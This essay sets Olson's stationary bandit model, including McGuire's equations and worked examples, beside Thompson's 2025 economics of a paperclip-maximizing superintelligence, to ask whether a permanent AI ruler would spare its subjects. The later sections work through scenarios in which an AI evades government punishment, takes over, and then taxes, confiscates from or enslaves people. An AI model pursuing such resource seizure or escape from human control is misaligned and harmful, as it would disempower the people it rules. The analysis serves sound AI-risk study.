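# Would a permanent AI ruler have reason to spare its subjects? Olson's stationary bandit and the argument from a lasting stake

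## Olson's argument: why a bandit who stays takes less

The economist Mancur Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, used the stationary bandit as a model of government. It explains why a ruler who cares only about his own income may still keep order, protect his subjects and leave them part of what they produce, because he expects to go on living off their output. A *roving bandit* has no stake in what his victims produce later, so he takes everything he can. A *stationary bandit* is a ruler who monopolizes theft in a territory and carries it out through regular taxation. Olson had warlords, absolute monarchs and communist dictators in mind.

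The same reasoning bears on a question in AI safety. If an AI system came to rule people permanently, it would have a lasting stake in them, as the stationary bandit does. That stake might give it reason to treat them tolerably, or it might only make the system more efficient at taking from them. The answer depends on what exactly restrains the bandit, and the argument has several parts that short summaries tend not to separate.

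Olson traces the idea to something he read as a student. The political scientist Edward Banfield had published an account of beliefs in a poor village in southern Italy. One villager, a monarchist, told Banfield that monarchy was the best kind of government because a king owns his country and will repair what goes wrong in it, as a householder repairs faulty wiring. The remark offended Olson's democratic convictions, but he could not deny that the owner of a country would have an incentive to make it productive. He wondered whether one could accept this and still make a case for democracy.

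Olson found part of the answer in 1920s China, where warlords controlled much of the country. Each conquered some territory with an armed band, made himself its lord, taxed the people heavily and kept much of the proceeds. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, was exceptional in how much he used his army to suppress bandits, and he defeated the fairly large force of a roving bandit called White Wolf. Apparently most people in Feng's domain much preferred him to the roving bandits. This is puzzling at first, since Feng stole from the same people year after year while the roving bandits soon moved on. Olson knew the case from a single biography, and his report of the people's preference is an impression, so although the case gave him the idea, it does little to test it.

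### Why settling down lowers the rate of theft

Roving bandits take what people have produced and remove their reason to produce anything else that could be stolen. A bandit who left a farmer half of his harvest would gain nothing, because he would be elsewhere when the next harvest came in, and another band might well have taken the other half by then. So each band takes all it can find, farmers plant little, and before long there is little to steal, which leaves the bandits worse off too.

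Now suppose one bandit seizes a territory, stays in it and keeps the others out. He cares about next year's harvest because he will be there for it, and whatever he leaves with a farmer remains until he comes to tax it, because no other bandit can take it. The word "stationary" covers both conditions, and the argument needs both. A bandit who settled among rivals he could not expel would be leaving grain for them, and one who had no rivals but planned to move on in the spring would have no reason to leave farmers their seed corn.

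Where both conditions hold, the bandit collects more by taking a regular share than by taking everything. His subjects know they will keep whatever is left after tax, so they plant, save and invest, and a share of the larger harvest is worth more than all of a small one. He also has a reason to forbid murder and maiming, since every subject is now a source of tax payments. Olson derives this protection from the bandit's interest in those payments, without appealing to sympathy or law.

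People must produce something worth taxing before anyone has reason to rule them. Olson points out that hunting and gathering bands had little or no incentive to subjugate one another or keep slaves, because captives could not produce enough beyond their own subsistence to make guarding them worthwhile. In his account, stationary banditry began with settled agriculture, when production and populations grew.

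The ruler also has an interest in paying for *public goods*, meaning goods such as order, roads and courts that raise everyone's output. Small groups can often supply these by agreement. In a band of fifty or a hundred people, each family gets a noticeable share of the benefit and can make its cooperation depend on the others'. In a society of a million, a person who works for public order bears the whole burden of his effort and receives about a millionth of the gain. Olson concludes that large societies do not obtain order through voluntary agreement, and he knows of no historical case in which one did.

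A ruler who taxes the whole territory, unlike any of its inhabitants, receives a share of every increase in its income. Olson calls this an *encompassing interest*, a stake in a society's output large enough that its holder gains from raising that output. Feng had such an interest, so he fought bandits to protect his tax base, and his subjects gained whatever his motives. Self-interest thus leads a bandit to settle down, wear a crown and replace anarchy with government, which Olson, borrowing Adam Smith's image, calls the "first blessing of the invisible hand".

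The villager's comparison of an autocrat to the owner of a house misleads in one respect. The owner of a single house competes with other owners, which limits the rent he can charge. An autocrat is more like the owner of all the wealth in a country, including its people's labour, and he has every reason to charge the monopoly price for all of it. He settled out of self-interest, and he extracts the largest surplus he can out of the same self-interest. Olson compares him to a rancher, who waters and protects his cattle for the same reason. The autocrat also keeps wanting more after he has enough palaces. The pyramids and Versailles were expensive, but Olson thinks most of the social cost of autocrats comes from their desire for military power, international prestige and larger domains, as with the dictators of the Soviet Union.

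The autocrat stops short of taking everything because his own revenue would suffer. Raising a low tax rate brings in more revenue, but past a certain point a higher rate discourages so much production that it brings in less. The rate at that turning point is the *revenue-maximizing tax rate*, and the rational autocrat sets his rate there. For historical support, Olson names the Bourbon kings of France, the Habsburg kings of Spain and the late Roman Empire, all of which, he says, collected as much as they could or set rates at least as high as the revenue-maximizing one. He gives no figures, and rulers who took all they could would also fit several other theories.

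### The model

McGuire and Olson (1996) turned the argument into a small mathematical model in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*. McGuire's later restatement in *Failures in Governance* (2001) is the easiest version to follow.

Let G be the ruler's spending on public goods. Potential output, Y(G), is the income people would produce with that spending if taxes discouraged nobody. It rises with G, but by less for each further dollar, and it is zero when G is zero, assuming that nothing is produced without some order. The ruler levies a single proportional tax at rate t. The tax makes work and investment less rewarding, so people produce only a share r(t) of potential output. That share is 1 when there is no tax and falls as the rate rises. The *deadweight loss*, 1 − r(t), is the share of potential output that people don't produce because of the tax.

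The income people actually produce is then r(t)Y(G). The ruler collects the fraction t of it, pays for the public goods, and keeps the rest. He chooses t and G to make this remainder as large as he can:

t r(t) Y(G) − G

Take the tax rate first and hold G still. A slightly higher rate brings in more from each dollar of income, in proportion to r(t). It also shrinks income, and the revenue lost that way is in proportion to t multiplied by the slope of r, written r′(t), which is a negative number. The ruler stops raising the rate when the two effects cancel:

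r(t) + t r′(t) = 0, which gives t* = −r(t*) / r′(t*)

This t* is the revenue-maximizing rate. Potential output multiplies both the gain and the loss, so it cancels out, and the ruler chooses the same rate however much he spends on roads and courts. The rate stays below 100 per cent only because people produce less when the ruler takes more, an effect represented by r(t).

With the rate settled, the ruler decides how much to spend. One more dollar of public goods raises potential output by Y′(G), the slope of Y at that level of spending, and raises actual income by r(t*)Y′(G). He collects only the fraction t* of that increase. He therefore goes on spending until his fraction of the gain just repays the dollar:

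t* r(t*) Y′(G) = 1, which gives r(t*) Y′(G) = 1/t*

The second form is the *reciprocal rule*: a ruler who receives a share s of national income spends on public goods until the last dollar raises that income by 1/s dollars. For an autocrat who lives on taxes alone, s is the tax rate. In Olson's example, a ruler who receives one third of any increase in income stops spending when the last dollar adds three dollars to national income. He would not build a road that added two dollars of income for each dollar it cost, even though it would make the society richer, because he would get back only 67 cents for each dollar he spent.

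The invented figures below illustrate the size of these effects. They follow the form of an example by McGuire, in which the loss from taxation follows a straight line, r(t) = 1 − t, and potential output is 64√G, but they use 40 in place of 64.

If r(t) = 1 − t, a tax of 30 per cent leaves production at 70 per cent of its potential, and a tax of 100 per cent stops it. Revenue is t(1 − t)Y(G), which is largest at t = 1/2. At that rate the autocrat collects a quarter of potential output, or 10√G, and his surplus is 10√G − G, which peaks at G = 25. (Spending either 16 or 36 would leave him 24.) Potential output is then 200, and people produce 100. He collects 50, spends 25 on public goods and nets 25, while the people keep 50. The reciprocal rule holds because another dollar of public goods would add four dollars to potential output and two to actual income, of which he would collect one.

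Everyone is much better off than under roving bandits. In the example r(1) = 0, so when bandits take everything, nobody produces and there is nothing to steal. The autocrat gains 25 by settling, and his subjects gain 50. The model makes the contrast as sharp as possible, since people in real anarchies do grow something and hide some of it.

The other comparison is with a society that taxes itself only to pay for public goods, which McGuire calls a consensual society. Here taxes must equal spending, so t(1 − t) × 40√G = G, and hence √G = 40t(1 − t). After tax, people keep (1 − t)² × 40√G, or 1600t(1 − t)³, which is largest at t = 1/4. At that rate, the society spends 56.25 on public goods, potential output is 300, and people produce 225 of it. They keep 168.75, more than three times what the autocrat leaves them. Under the autocrat, they have 118.75 less, while he gains 25.

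The gap is so wide because the autocrat does damage both through his tax rate and through the public goods he doesn't buy. An autocrat who has already pushed the rate to its peak buys public goods out of money he would collect anyway, so a dollar of them costs him a dollar. The consensual society has no such surplus, so to spend another dollar it must raise its tax rate and count the added deadweight loss as part of the cost. In McGuire's general account, the autocrat still stops spending sooner, at a point where another dollar would bring society a higher return than it would in the consensual case. In the straight-line example, the last dollar spent happens to return two dollars of income in both cases. The autocrat's public goods fall short there only because his tax has already shrunk the economy they serve, with people producing half of potential output under him and three quarters under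 the consensual government.

McGuire's variation on corruption shows what the monopoly on theft contributes. In his example with public spending of 64, an autocrat with honest tax collectors taxes at one half, keeps a surplus of 64 and leaves the citizens 128. McGuire then lets the collectors extort for themselves as much as they pass to the treasury. The autocrat responds by cutting his own rate to one quarter, so citizens still hand over half of their income. But he now receives only a quarter of any increase in income, so by the reciprocal rule he stops spending when the last dollar adds four dollars to it. Public spending falls from 64 to 16. The citizens keep 64, the autocrat nets 16 and the collectors get 32, so the thieves together have less than the autocrat had alone. The total rate of theft is the same, but splitting the take greatly weakens the autocrat's incentive to maintain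 the country.

The result about public goods is less general than the result about taxes. McGuire (2015), in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, notes that the 1996 model holds labour fixed and counts only the discouragement from a lower reward. If people also choose how much to work, and becoming poorer changes that choice, heavy extraction can shrink the tax base so much that the ruler invests more to recover some of it. An autocrat may then provide more public capital than a consensual government would, so narrow rulers may not always underinvest. This does not mean they leave more to the people, and McGuire finds welfare losses from the tax even where investment is efficient.

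### Why a ruling majority takes less

The second half of Olson's answer to the villager concerns democracy, and it assumes that elected politicians have no better motives than bandits. Olson imagines a leader who will use any means to win, including taxing the whole population and giving the money to the majority that elects him. Would such a majority set the tax rate as high as an autocrat does?

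A majority would not tax at the revenue-maximizing rate, because its members also earn a living in the market. A tiny tax cut from that rate leaves collections unchanged, because the revenue curve is flat at its peak, but it raises national income. An autocrat gains nothing from this. A majority collects the same taxes and earns more in the market, so it will always want a rate below the autocrat's. Olson gives an example in which the revenue-maximizing rate is one third and the majority earns one third of national income. The last dollar of tax that an autocrat collects lowers national income by three dollars. He bears one third of that loss, so he breaks even. A majority that collected the same dollar would lose one dollar in tax receipts and another in market earnings.

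McGuire and Olson put this in general form. Let F be the fraction of market income that the ruling group earns. From every dollar that the country produces, the group receives its own earnings after tax and the tax that everyone pays, which makes a total share of

S = F + (1 − F)t

and it chooses t and G to maximize S r(t) Y(G) − G. The tax rate that does this is

t = −r(t)/r′(t) − F/(1 − F)

An autocrat, with F = 0, taxes at the revenue-maximizing rate. As the group's own earnings grow, it bears more of the deadweight loss and so taxes less. The reciprocal rule still applies with S as the share, so the group spends on public goods until the last dollar adds 1/S dollars to national income.

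In the invented example, a ruling group that earns a quarter of market income sets the tax at one third. It spends about 44 on public goods and transfers about 15 to itself. People outside the group keep about 89 between them, compared with the 50 that the autocrat left his whole population. If the group's share of market income rises to a third, its preferred tax rate falls to one quarter and its preferred spending rises to 56.25. The tax then raises exactly enough to cover that spending, leaving nothing to redistribute. The group, acting only for itself, chooses the same tax rate and spending as the consensual society.

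| Who rules (invented figures) | Tax rate | Public goods | Income produced | Surplus the rulers transfer to themselves | Left with earners after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocrat with no market income | 1/2 | 25 | 100 | 25 | 50 |
| Group earning a quarter of income | 1/3 | 44.4 | 177.8 | 14.8 | 118.5 |
| Group earning a third or more, or a consensual society | 1/4 | 56.25 | 225 | 0 | 168.75 |

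McGuire and Olson call an interest this broad "super-encompassing", and they prove that any ruling group has such an interest if F is large enough. The threshold of a third depends on the chosen functions. Where public goods raise output less, the group needs a larger stake before it stops taking from the others.

The proof assumes that one tax rate applies to everybody, rulers included, and that one set of public goods serves the whole economy. McGuire drops this assumption to study what he calls internal colonization. A home population governs itself by consensus and also controls a second population within the same borders, which has its own tax rate, roads and courts. The home government taxes its own members moderately, and sometimes not at all. In the colony, it sets the tax at the revenue-maximizing rate, provides the amount of public goods that a selfish dictator would, and spends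 the revenue on its own citizens. So the ruling group's stake in its own part of the economy, however broad, protects outsiders only as long as the group cannot tax them separately.

Under the reciprocal rule, a group with a narrow stake will accept far more harm to society than one with a broad stake. Suppose a majority earns three fifths of national income in the market and takes another fifth by redistribution. With a total share of four fifths, it stops taking when its last dollar costs the country $1.25. A typical American lobby represents less than one per cent of the country's earning capacity, so Olson says it has an incentive to stop only when the cost to society is at least a hundred times what the lobby wins. He argues that a majority acting as one interest redistributes less than a dictator, but he does not conclude that democracies necessarily do, since small parties and special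 interests often determine their policies.

That reservation matters because the most obvious evidence goes against the theory. In *An Olsonian puzzle*, Dourado compared government spending with a democracy index across 162 countries and found that more democratic countries have larger public sectors. For a country of average wealth, he estimated spending at about 24.5 per cent of GDP under a completely autocratic government and about 37.5 per cent under a completely democratic one. The correlation remained when he used tax burdens instead of spending and when he controlled for income per head. In the worked example, the autocrat takes half of national income and the consensual society takes a quarter, so the theory predicts tax shares badly.

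Olson's argument can be defended in two ways, though neither defence comes with figures. Budgets record taxes but miss much of what autocrats take by other means, such as confiscation and debased currency. Olson notes that Stalin's system of implicit taxation took a larger share of output than any other kind of regime had managed. Lobbies and small parties may also account for some of the spending in democracies. Dourado's comparison largely leaves Olson's reasoning about the autocrat himself untested, because it does not show whether autocrats who feel secure take less than those who do not.

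### How long the ruler expects to stay

McGuire and Olson's equations have no time variable. McGuire describes their autocrat as an enduring one with an infinitely long-lived dynasty, and the model relies on this assumption. A ruler with less time would be tempted to seize the mill as well as tax the miller, and the model leaves this temptation out.

Olson argues that a ruler who expects a short tenure gains by seizing any asset whose tax yield over that tenure is less than its value. Suppose a mill is worth 100 and pays 5 a year in tax. A ruler who expects to last ten years would collect only 50 in tax, so he does better to seize the mill, while one who expects to last thirty years would collect 150 and does better to leave it with its owner. The break-even point is twenty years, or somewhat later if the ruler values future money less than present money. A ruler with a short tenure would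 seize land and buildings first, because their yearly yield is small relative to their price, and these are the assets that need long-term investment if a country is to grow.

The same short view gives an autocrat reason to ignore long-term contracts, repudiate debts and print money that later causes inflation. Olson says that an autocrat with no reason to consider the country's future output becomes a roving bandit, because he has the same incentives. This is why Olson remarks that subjects who cry "long live the king" have good reason to be sincere. Even a long view has its full benefit only if subjects believe the autocrat holds it, and his promises are never completely credible because no court can enforce them.

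A ruler's reason to spare particular people and assets depends on how long he expects to control them. Olson adds in a note that war can shorten that time even for a ruler who is confident of remaining in power somewhere. If he cannot tell which provinces he will hold next year, he has little reason to spare the ones he holds now, and complete uncertainty about his borders would make him a roving bandit in all of them. Drawing on the anthropologist Robert Carneiro, Olson observes that the earliest states arose mainly on farmland enclosed by deserts, mountains or coasts. Such land gave a ruler frontiers he could defend and left the people he defeated few other places to support themselves.

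## The case that a lasting stake would restrain an AI ruler

More than three centuries before Olson, Thomas Hobbes argued that a king's self-interest benefits his subjects. In *Leviathan* (1651), in the chapter *Of the Several Kinds of Commonwealth by Institution*, he says that everyone who governs also has private interests, and usually puts them first when they conflict with the public interest. The public therefore does best where the two are most closely aligned, which Hobbes thinks happens under a monarchy. A king's riches, power and honour come only from the riches, strength and reputation of his subjects, and he is not safe if they are too poor or too divided to fight his enemies. A corrupt member of an assembly, he argues, may gain more from treacherous advice or a civil war than from the country's prosperity.

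Hobbes admits that a monarch can take everything a subject owns to enrich a favourite. He calls this a great and inevitable inconvenience, although he adds that assemblies have the same power and more favourites. The problem follows from his own argument, because a king's interest lies in his subjects' total wealth, which hardly changes when one of them is ruined. Hobbes also relies on the king's need for soldiers, which an AI ruler without enemies would not have. That would leave only its interest in its subjects' wealth, and John Locke later objected that a man protects his working animals for the same kind of reason.

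In a passage that Nick Land quotes in *The Dark Enlightenment*, the economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe compares a hereditary king, who regards the territory and its people as his personal property, with an elected politician, whom he calls a temporary caretaker. Both exploit the country as monopolists, but the caretaker owns only its current use and can profit from it only while he holds office. A king who ruins the country lowers the value of something he expects to keep and pass on, while a caretaker leaves the loss to his successor. Olson makes the same point about short tenure, but Hoppe uses it against democracy. His argument leaves out the voters, who go on living in the country and who, in McGuire and Olson's model, give a ruling majority reason to tax less than an autocrat would. Hoppe himself prefers what he calls a private law society, which has no monopolist, to either monarchy or democracy.

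Real kings are poor evidence for these arguments, partly because they fear overthrow and want things other than money. In 2007 Curtis Yarvin, a programmer who blogged as Mencius Moldbug, avoided both problems by imagining Fnargl, an alien ruler whom nobody can harm and who wants only gold. Fnargl doesn't need secret police, because no plot against him could succeed, and he benefits from having subjects rich enough to pay him.

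Yarvin soon retreated from the example. In a second post on Unqualified Reservations, *The Fnargland Grand Challenge*, he concedes that rule by Fnargl has "unsolvable problems" and that his readers had spotted them all, but he doesn't list them. In his revised story, you find a magic ring on a new, empty island 300 miles on each side. Whoever wears the ring is invulnerable and can kill anybody on the island. A company owns the ring, keeps it in Switzerland and brings it over only when necessary. To make money, the company has to attract immigrants, give them laws and find a way to tax them.

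This changes the argument a good deal, because the company has to attract its subjects, whereas Fnargl's had nowhere else to go. The company therefore has a reason to govern well that Fnargl lacked. Yarvin also allows that the company might earn most by admitting only "a few very special rich people". A ruler who maximizes revenue has an interest in good taxpayers, who may be a small part of mankind.

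Scott Alexander's *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ* (Slate Star Codex, 2013) disputes the wider claim that self-interest makes monarchs govern well, as argued by Yarvin and others who wanted to bring back monarchy. In the copy at Slate Star Codex Abridged, Alexander objects that these writers treat a self-interested king as a rational money-maximizer, when he may have religious preferences, enjoy cruelty or like the colour blue. In 1987, the dictator of Burma cancelled the existing banknotes to print new ones in multiples of nine, a number he liked, and many people lost their savings. Yarvin had called a royal family a family business, and Alexander replied that North Korea is one too, and that the Kims have done very well out of it.

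North Korea is a weaker example than Burma, because the Kims have reason to fear overthrow, and Yarvin had assumed that fear away. The objection about odd preferences is harder to escape. Fnargl spares his subjects only because Yarvin gave him a taste for something that subjects can supply. (Alexander added a note in 2014 that he no longer endorsed everything in the FAQ, but the section he singled out as weak was a different one.)

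A human ruler in Fnargl's position could not be secure. In 2007 the economics site Econlib published an argument that company-run city-states would invite coups. Shareholders and managers settle their disputes peacefully because a government has authority over them. If Microsoft owned all the land around Seattle and answered to nobody, a group of colonels would have strong reason to seize it. Yarvin did not admire actual dictators, and Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Moldbug Sold Out*, credits him with admitting that those of the twentieth century were horrifying. An AI system that nobody could depose and that wanted one thing without limit would be closer to Fnargl than any king has been.

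### Thompson's superintelligence and the zinc

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) applies this reasoning to a *superintelligence*, an AI system far more capable than people at practically every task. He argues that such a system would often stop short of taking everything people own, because taking everything would leave it with less. Many writers on AI safety expect a superintelligence whose goals differ from ours to destroy or permanently disempower humanity, since it would have both the motive to take what people own and the means to do it. Thompson accepts that it would have the motive and, in most of his cases, the means.

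His superintelligence gives no weight to human welfare. Its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, an example he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, so it needs zinc, which people own. It can buy the zinc at the market price, using money, effort or computing power, or it can steal it.

Thompson needs to assume only one thing about the AI's character, that it economizes. Whatever its final goal, it will reach that goal more fully if it uses the means that take the fewest resources. Writers on AI safety already argue that acquiring resources and staying in existence would help with almost any goal, so very different systems would pursue them. Thompson adds economizing to the list. If he is right, anything that makes theft take more resources will affect the behaviour of a system that cares nothing for its victims.

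He sets out four cases, each leaving people with fewer means of protecting themselves than the last. In the mildest, the superintelligence is strong enough to steal but not to escape punishment. A government can fine it, limit its electricity and computing power, cut off its internet access or keep a bond it posted as a promise of good behaviour. The superintelligence first chooses whether to trade or steal. If it steals, people decide whether to punish it.

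The outcome depends on whether people would carry out the punishment. The superintelligence prefers theft without punishment to trade, and trade to theft with punishment. Suppose people would lose 80 from the theft and spend 30 to recover the zinc and punish the thief. They would punish it, and the superintelligence can work this out beforehand, so it buys the zinc. If they would have to spend 120, they would put up with the loss, and the superintelligence steals. (The figures are invented; Thompson uses letters.) He notes that people might reasonably tolerate some theft by AI systems, just as societies tolerate some crime because preventing all of it would be too expensive.

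This case is about ordinary law enforcement and does not involve a lasting stake, but it shows how Thompson reasons. He asks what each course of action would bring the superintelligence, without asking whether the superintelligence is good.

### Rival rulers and the threat to leave

Thompson next supposes that the superintelligence can undo or evade any punishment a government imposes, so in a single encounter it would steal everything. The scenario also includes other, equally strong superintelligences nearby, none of which can take what another holds. Each has a monopoly on theft in its own area, and people can move some of their zinc production from one area to another.

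The game now repeats without end. In each period the local ruler can trade, steal everything or *skim*, which means taking little enough that people stay. Thompson assumes that people leave for good if the ruler ever steals everything. A ruler that does so gets one large haul and then a small income from whatever remains, while a ruler that skims collects a moderate amount in every period. A patient ruler therefore skims. Thompson calls the result a "market for theft", in which rulers compete for people by taking less from them. He draws on the economist Charles Tiebout's theory (1956) that people can choose among local governments by moving.

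Thompson's rulers have separate territories and compete to have people live there, which gives each of them a reason to be less greedy than the others. Olson's peasants suffer when several bandits compete, but those bandits, like McGuire's corrupt tax collectors, are robbing the same people.

The threat of leaving restrains a ruler only if a neighbouring ruler is less greedy, since moving would achieve nothing if every ruler stole everything. Thompson assumes this difference instead of deriving it. He suggests that a rival might take less because it has little use for zinc, is more benevolent or is better at stealing. A ruler has to leave people only slightly better off than they would be after moving, so the harder it is to move, the more the ruler can take. Rulers could also agree not to compete, which Thompson recognizes would bring people to the situation in his next case.

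### A ruler with no rivals

Here nobody can punish the superintelligence or escape it. Thompson's people are like Carneiro's farmers, surrounded by desert or mountains. They have no decisions left to make in the model, so the outcome depends entirely on what the ruler prefers. This situation is the closest to permanent AI rule.

Thompson adopts Olson's idea of an encompassing interest. A ruler this dominant has in effect a property right in everything people will ever produce. It can trade, steal everything or tax. By taxing, Thompson means taking some of what people produce (zinc, in his example) and giving nothing in return, but leaving enough that they still have a reason to make more. He describes this as a kind of theft.

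Let S be what the ruler gets in the first period if it steals everything, and T what it gets in each period from taxing. After a total theft, people have little reason to produce or have lost the means, so the ruler can steal only a smaller amount, s, in each later period. Thompson assumes that S > T > s. He also assumes that buying zinc brings the ruler less than taxing does, so the ruler never trades.

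To compare a large gain now with smaller gains later, he uses a *discount factor*, written δ, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a payoff one period later is worth today. A ruler with a discount factor of 0.9 values 100 units of zinc next period as much as 90 now, and a more patient ruler has a discount factor nearer to 1. Taxing for ever is then worth

T + δT + δ²T + … = T/(1 − δ)

and stealing everything at once, then taking what little people make afterwards, is worth

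S + δs/(1 − δ)

The ruler taxes if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives T ≥ S − δS + δs, which rearranges to

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T, or δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)

The left side of the middle inequality is the discounted loss that theft causes in the next period, and the right side is the extra zinc that theft brings now. The comparison has the same form in the case of rival rulers, except that the ruler's later income falls there because people leave rather than because they stop producing.

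Suppose the ruler could steal 100 now, or tax 40 in every period, and that after a theft it could get only 10 in each later period. By taxing, the ruler gives up 60 in the first period and gains an extra 30 in every later one. Taxing is worth more if the discount factor is above (100 − 40)/(100 − 10), or 0.67. With a discount factor of 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and stealing 190. With a discount factor of 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and stealing 110, so the ruler steals. If a period is a year, the ruler would choose theft only if it discounted the future by more than 50 per cent a year, which few investors do.

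The threshold moves a great deal with the figures, as these invented cases show:

| Stolen at once (S) | Taxed each period (T) | Stolen in each later period (s) | Lowest discount factor at which the ruler taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 10 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 40 | 10 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 20 | 10 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 40 | 35 | 0.92 |

A ruler who can raise a lot in tax needs little patience to prefer taxing people to taking everything. In the last row, people produce almost as much after the ruler has taken everything, so only a very patient ruler chooses to tax. People are safest when confiscation makes them stop working. Anything that keeps them working anyway, such as force, weakens the ruler's reason for restraint.

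Thompson adds that a self-interested ruler might do more than leave people enough to carry on. It might look after them, since they produce the zinc. It might also limit its own power, by fixing a tax schedule, promising due process before it takes anything or capping its share, because people invest more if they trust such limits. Suppose people who fear confiscation produce 80, and the ruler takes half. If a firm cap of 45 per cent led them to produce 100, the ruler would collect 45 instead of 40, and they would keep 55 instead of 40. According to studies by Yoram Barzel and Edgar Kiser that Thompson cites, rulers sometimes did limit themselves for this reason. But the argument requires people to believe a promise that nobody can enforce, a difficulty for autocrats that Olson had already identified.

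He extends the reasoning to pollution. A ruler whose paperclip factories damage people's ability to produce zinc would bear part of the loss, so a patient ruler would keep pollution low enough for production to continue. That limit is looser than one people would accept, and it covers only damage that reduces output.

### Payment in advance

In Thompson's last case, the superintelligence has no lasting stake. It meets people only once, perhaps because many AI systems have uncertain claims on the same zinc and none can count on being there later. In Olson's terms it is a roving bandit, and by the argument so far, it would take everything.

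Thompson's answer comes from the economist Peter Leeson's work (2007) on trade with bandits in late precolonial west central Africa. A bandit cannot steal goods that people haven't made yet. In this version, people move first and choose whether to produce a large amount of zinc for sale or only what they need. If they produce for sale, the superintelligence takes the zinc. If they produce only for subsistence, there is almost nothing to take, and the superintelligence could put the energy and attention needed to steal it to better use elsewhere. It can then either ignore them or pay in advance for zinc they promise to make.

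Let E be what the superintelligence gains from a completed trade and I what it gains from ignoring people and getting its resources some other way. The zinc arrives only after a delay, so the trade is worth βE today, where β is the discount factor for that delay. The superintelligence pays in advance if βE is at least as large as I, or β ≥ I/E. If a trade is worth 50 and ignoring people is worth 30, again in invented figures, β must be at least 0.6. Otherwise it leaves people alone with a subsistence living. The superintelligence does not rob them in either case, even though it could and has no future dealings with them to protect.

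Thompson says that humanity's welfare gets worse from each case to the next, but by his own payoffs, people who are paid in advance do as well as those who trade under a government that can punish theft, and better than the monopolist's taxed subjects. This odd result arises because the model lets people who are paid in advance refuse to produce, and the superintelligence cannot force them, while the monopolist's subjects have no choices. Thompson does not explain why a superintelligence too strong for any government could not force people to work.

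The promise to deliver is also easier to keep in the model than it would be in practice. Thompson gives people the same gain from the sale whether they make the zinc or pocket the payment and make nothing, so the work is no burden to them. If they default, the superintelligence takes what little they have, so they never default. If the work were a burden, people who own almost nothing might prefer to keep the payment and lose their few possessions. A superintelligence that could foresee this would not pay. The model also includes only one superintelligence, whereas a real trade would need some protection from the other AI systems whose claims made this a one-time encounter, since they could steal the payment from the people or the zinc before the buyer collects it.

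### What has to go wrong

Thompson concludes from the four cases that the worst outcome, full confiscation, happens only if people can neither punish the superintelligence nor leave, and the superintelligence is impatient. He presents this as a correction to the common belief that power and misaligned goals are enough for catastrophe.

The three conditions are less independent than this suggests. A system strong enough to defeat every government is probably strong enough to close its borders, and once it has defeated its rivals, people have nowhere else to go. Subjects of a permanent AI ruler with no competitors can therefore neither punish it nor escape it, and they depend on its patience alone. This makes the conclusion more reassuring about a future with several competing AI systems than about one in which a single system rules.

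Thompson expects that system to be patient. Unlike a person, a digital system has no natural lifespan, because it can be backed up. Most of its existence lies in the future, so he infers that it would weigh the future far more heavily than a person does. If so, a ruling AI system would easily pass a threshold like 0.67. It would itself have the "artificial eternity of life" that Hobbes thought a monarchy needed the right of succession to provide. But a long life only lets a ruler collect later payoffs. How much it values them depends on its goals, and Thompson himself warns that deliberately building short-sighted AI systems could make powerful ones more predatory.

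Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery. A slave-owner owns another person's output and pays no market wage for it, so a superintelligence that enslaved people would have the same interest in keeping them productive as one that taxed them. It would provide food, health care and education as far as these raised the long-run value of what it took, and it would avoid torture where torture reduced output. Thompson calls this a shield against "gratuitous cruelty", but the ruler's interest would not prevent cruelty that increased output.

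Thompson shows, given his assumptions, that a ruler without goodwill can have reason to keep its subjects alive and working. His argument is stronger than Hobbes's in one respect, since he needs no foreign enemies to make strong subjects useful, and more exact than Yarvin's, since he states how patient the ruler has to be. In *Self-regulating artificial general intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans had reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. He argued that a paperclip-maximizing system might not seize everything because it could not control the other AI systems it would need to do so. Thompson takes the harder case, in which it could control them. Marginal Revolution's *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence*, which shared Thompson's paper, complained that people who predict AI doom had produced few formal models of it, and added that the aim was to build up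 a literature in which no single paper is the final word.

### The assumptions behind the result

The monopolist has reason for restraint only if its subjects produce something to tax, and Thompson argues in a footnote that they would. Even if the superintelligence could make zinc better than people can, its time might be worth more on other work, so it would leave zinc to them. This is the principle of comparative advantage. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* objects that trade protects people only if the superintelligence cannot get the same thing more cheaply elsewhere.

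The model does not test that protection. Thompson's ruler can only trade, steal or tax. It has no option of *replacement*, which means using machines, and the land and energy people occupy, in place of people's production. After a theft it receives only s, whatever people still make, and Thompson sets s below the tax yield. The model therefore shows that a ruler with no other source of zinc would be worse off destroying its taxpayers, but it does not estimate how long a superintelligence would lack another source.

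Thompson discusses a superintelligence that needs nothing from people. He argues that it would have little reason to steal but might harm them as a side effect of its projects. People might then pay it to stop, as in the economist Ronald Coase's argument that the parties to a harm can bargain over it if the costs of bargaining are low enough. The greater the harm, the more they would be willing to pay. But such a system may want nothing that people have, and the worse it harms them, the less they will have to offer.

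The last gap is that Thompson's model doesn't show how much people who remain worth taxing get to keep. Thompson says only that taxation hurts them less than theft. McGuire and Olson calculated an autocrat's tax rate and how much production it prevents, but Thompson treats the tax as a fixed payoff to the ruler. A tax of 40 might mean that people produce 100 and keep 60, or that they produce 50 and keep 10. The ruler receives 40 either way, so the threshold is 0.67 in both cases.

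The condition is also easiest to meet when the ruler takes the most. If people kept producing 100 while handing over 90, the threshold would fall from 0.67 to 0.11, and even a very impatient ruler would choose taxation over theft. Thompson would count that as avoiding catastrophe. His condition covers only whether the ruler leaves people enough to keep working, not whether their lives are worth much beyond that.

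## The case that a lasting stake only makes taking more efficient

Olson compared the stationary bandit to a rancher to correct writers who called such states "predatory". A wolf does nothing for the elk it hunts, whereas a rancher keeps his cattle watered and safe. Olson thought the word "predatory" hid how much people had gained from settled rule. He wrote that civilization developed largely under stationary bandits from the first Mesopotamian empire to about the French Revolution. But a rancher also sells his cattle, and he learns about feed and disease to get more beef out of the herd. A critic can therefore use the same comparison to argue that a permanent ruler may look after its subjects only to get more out of them.

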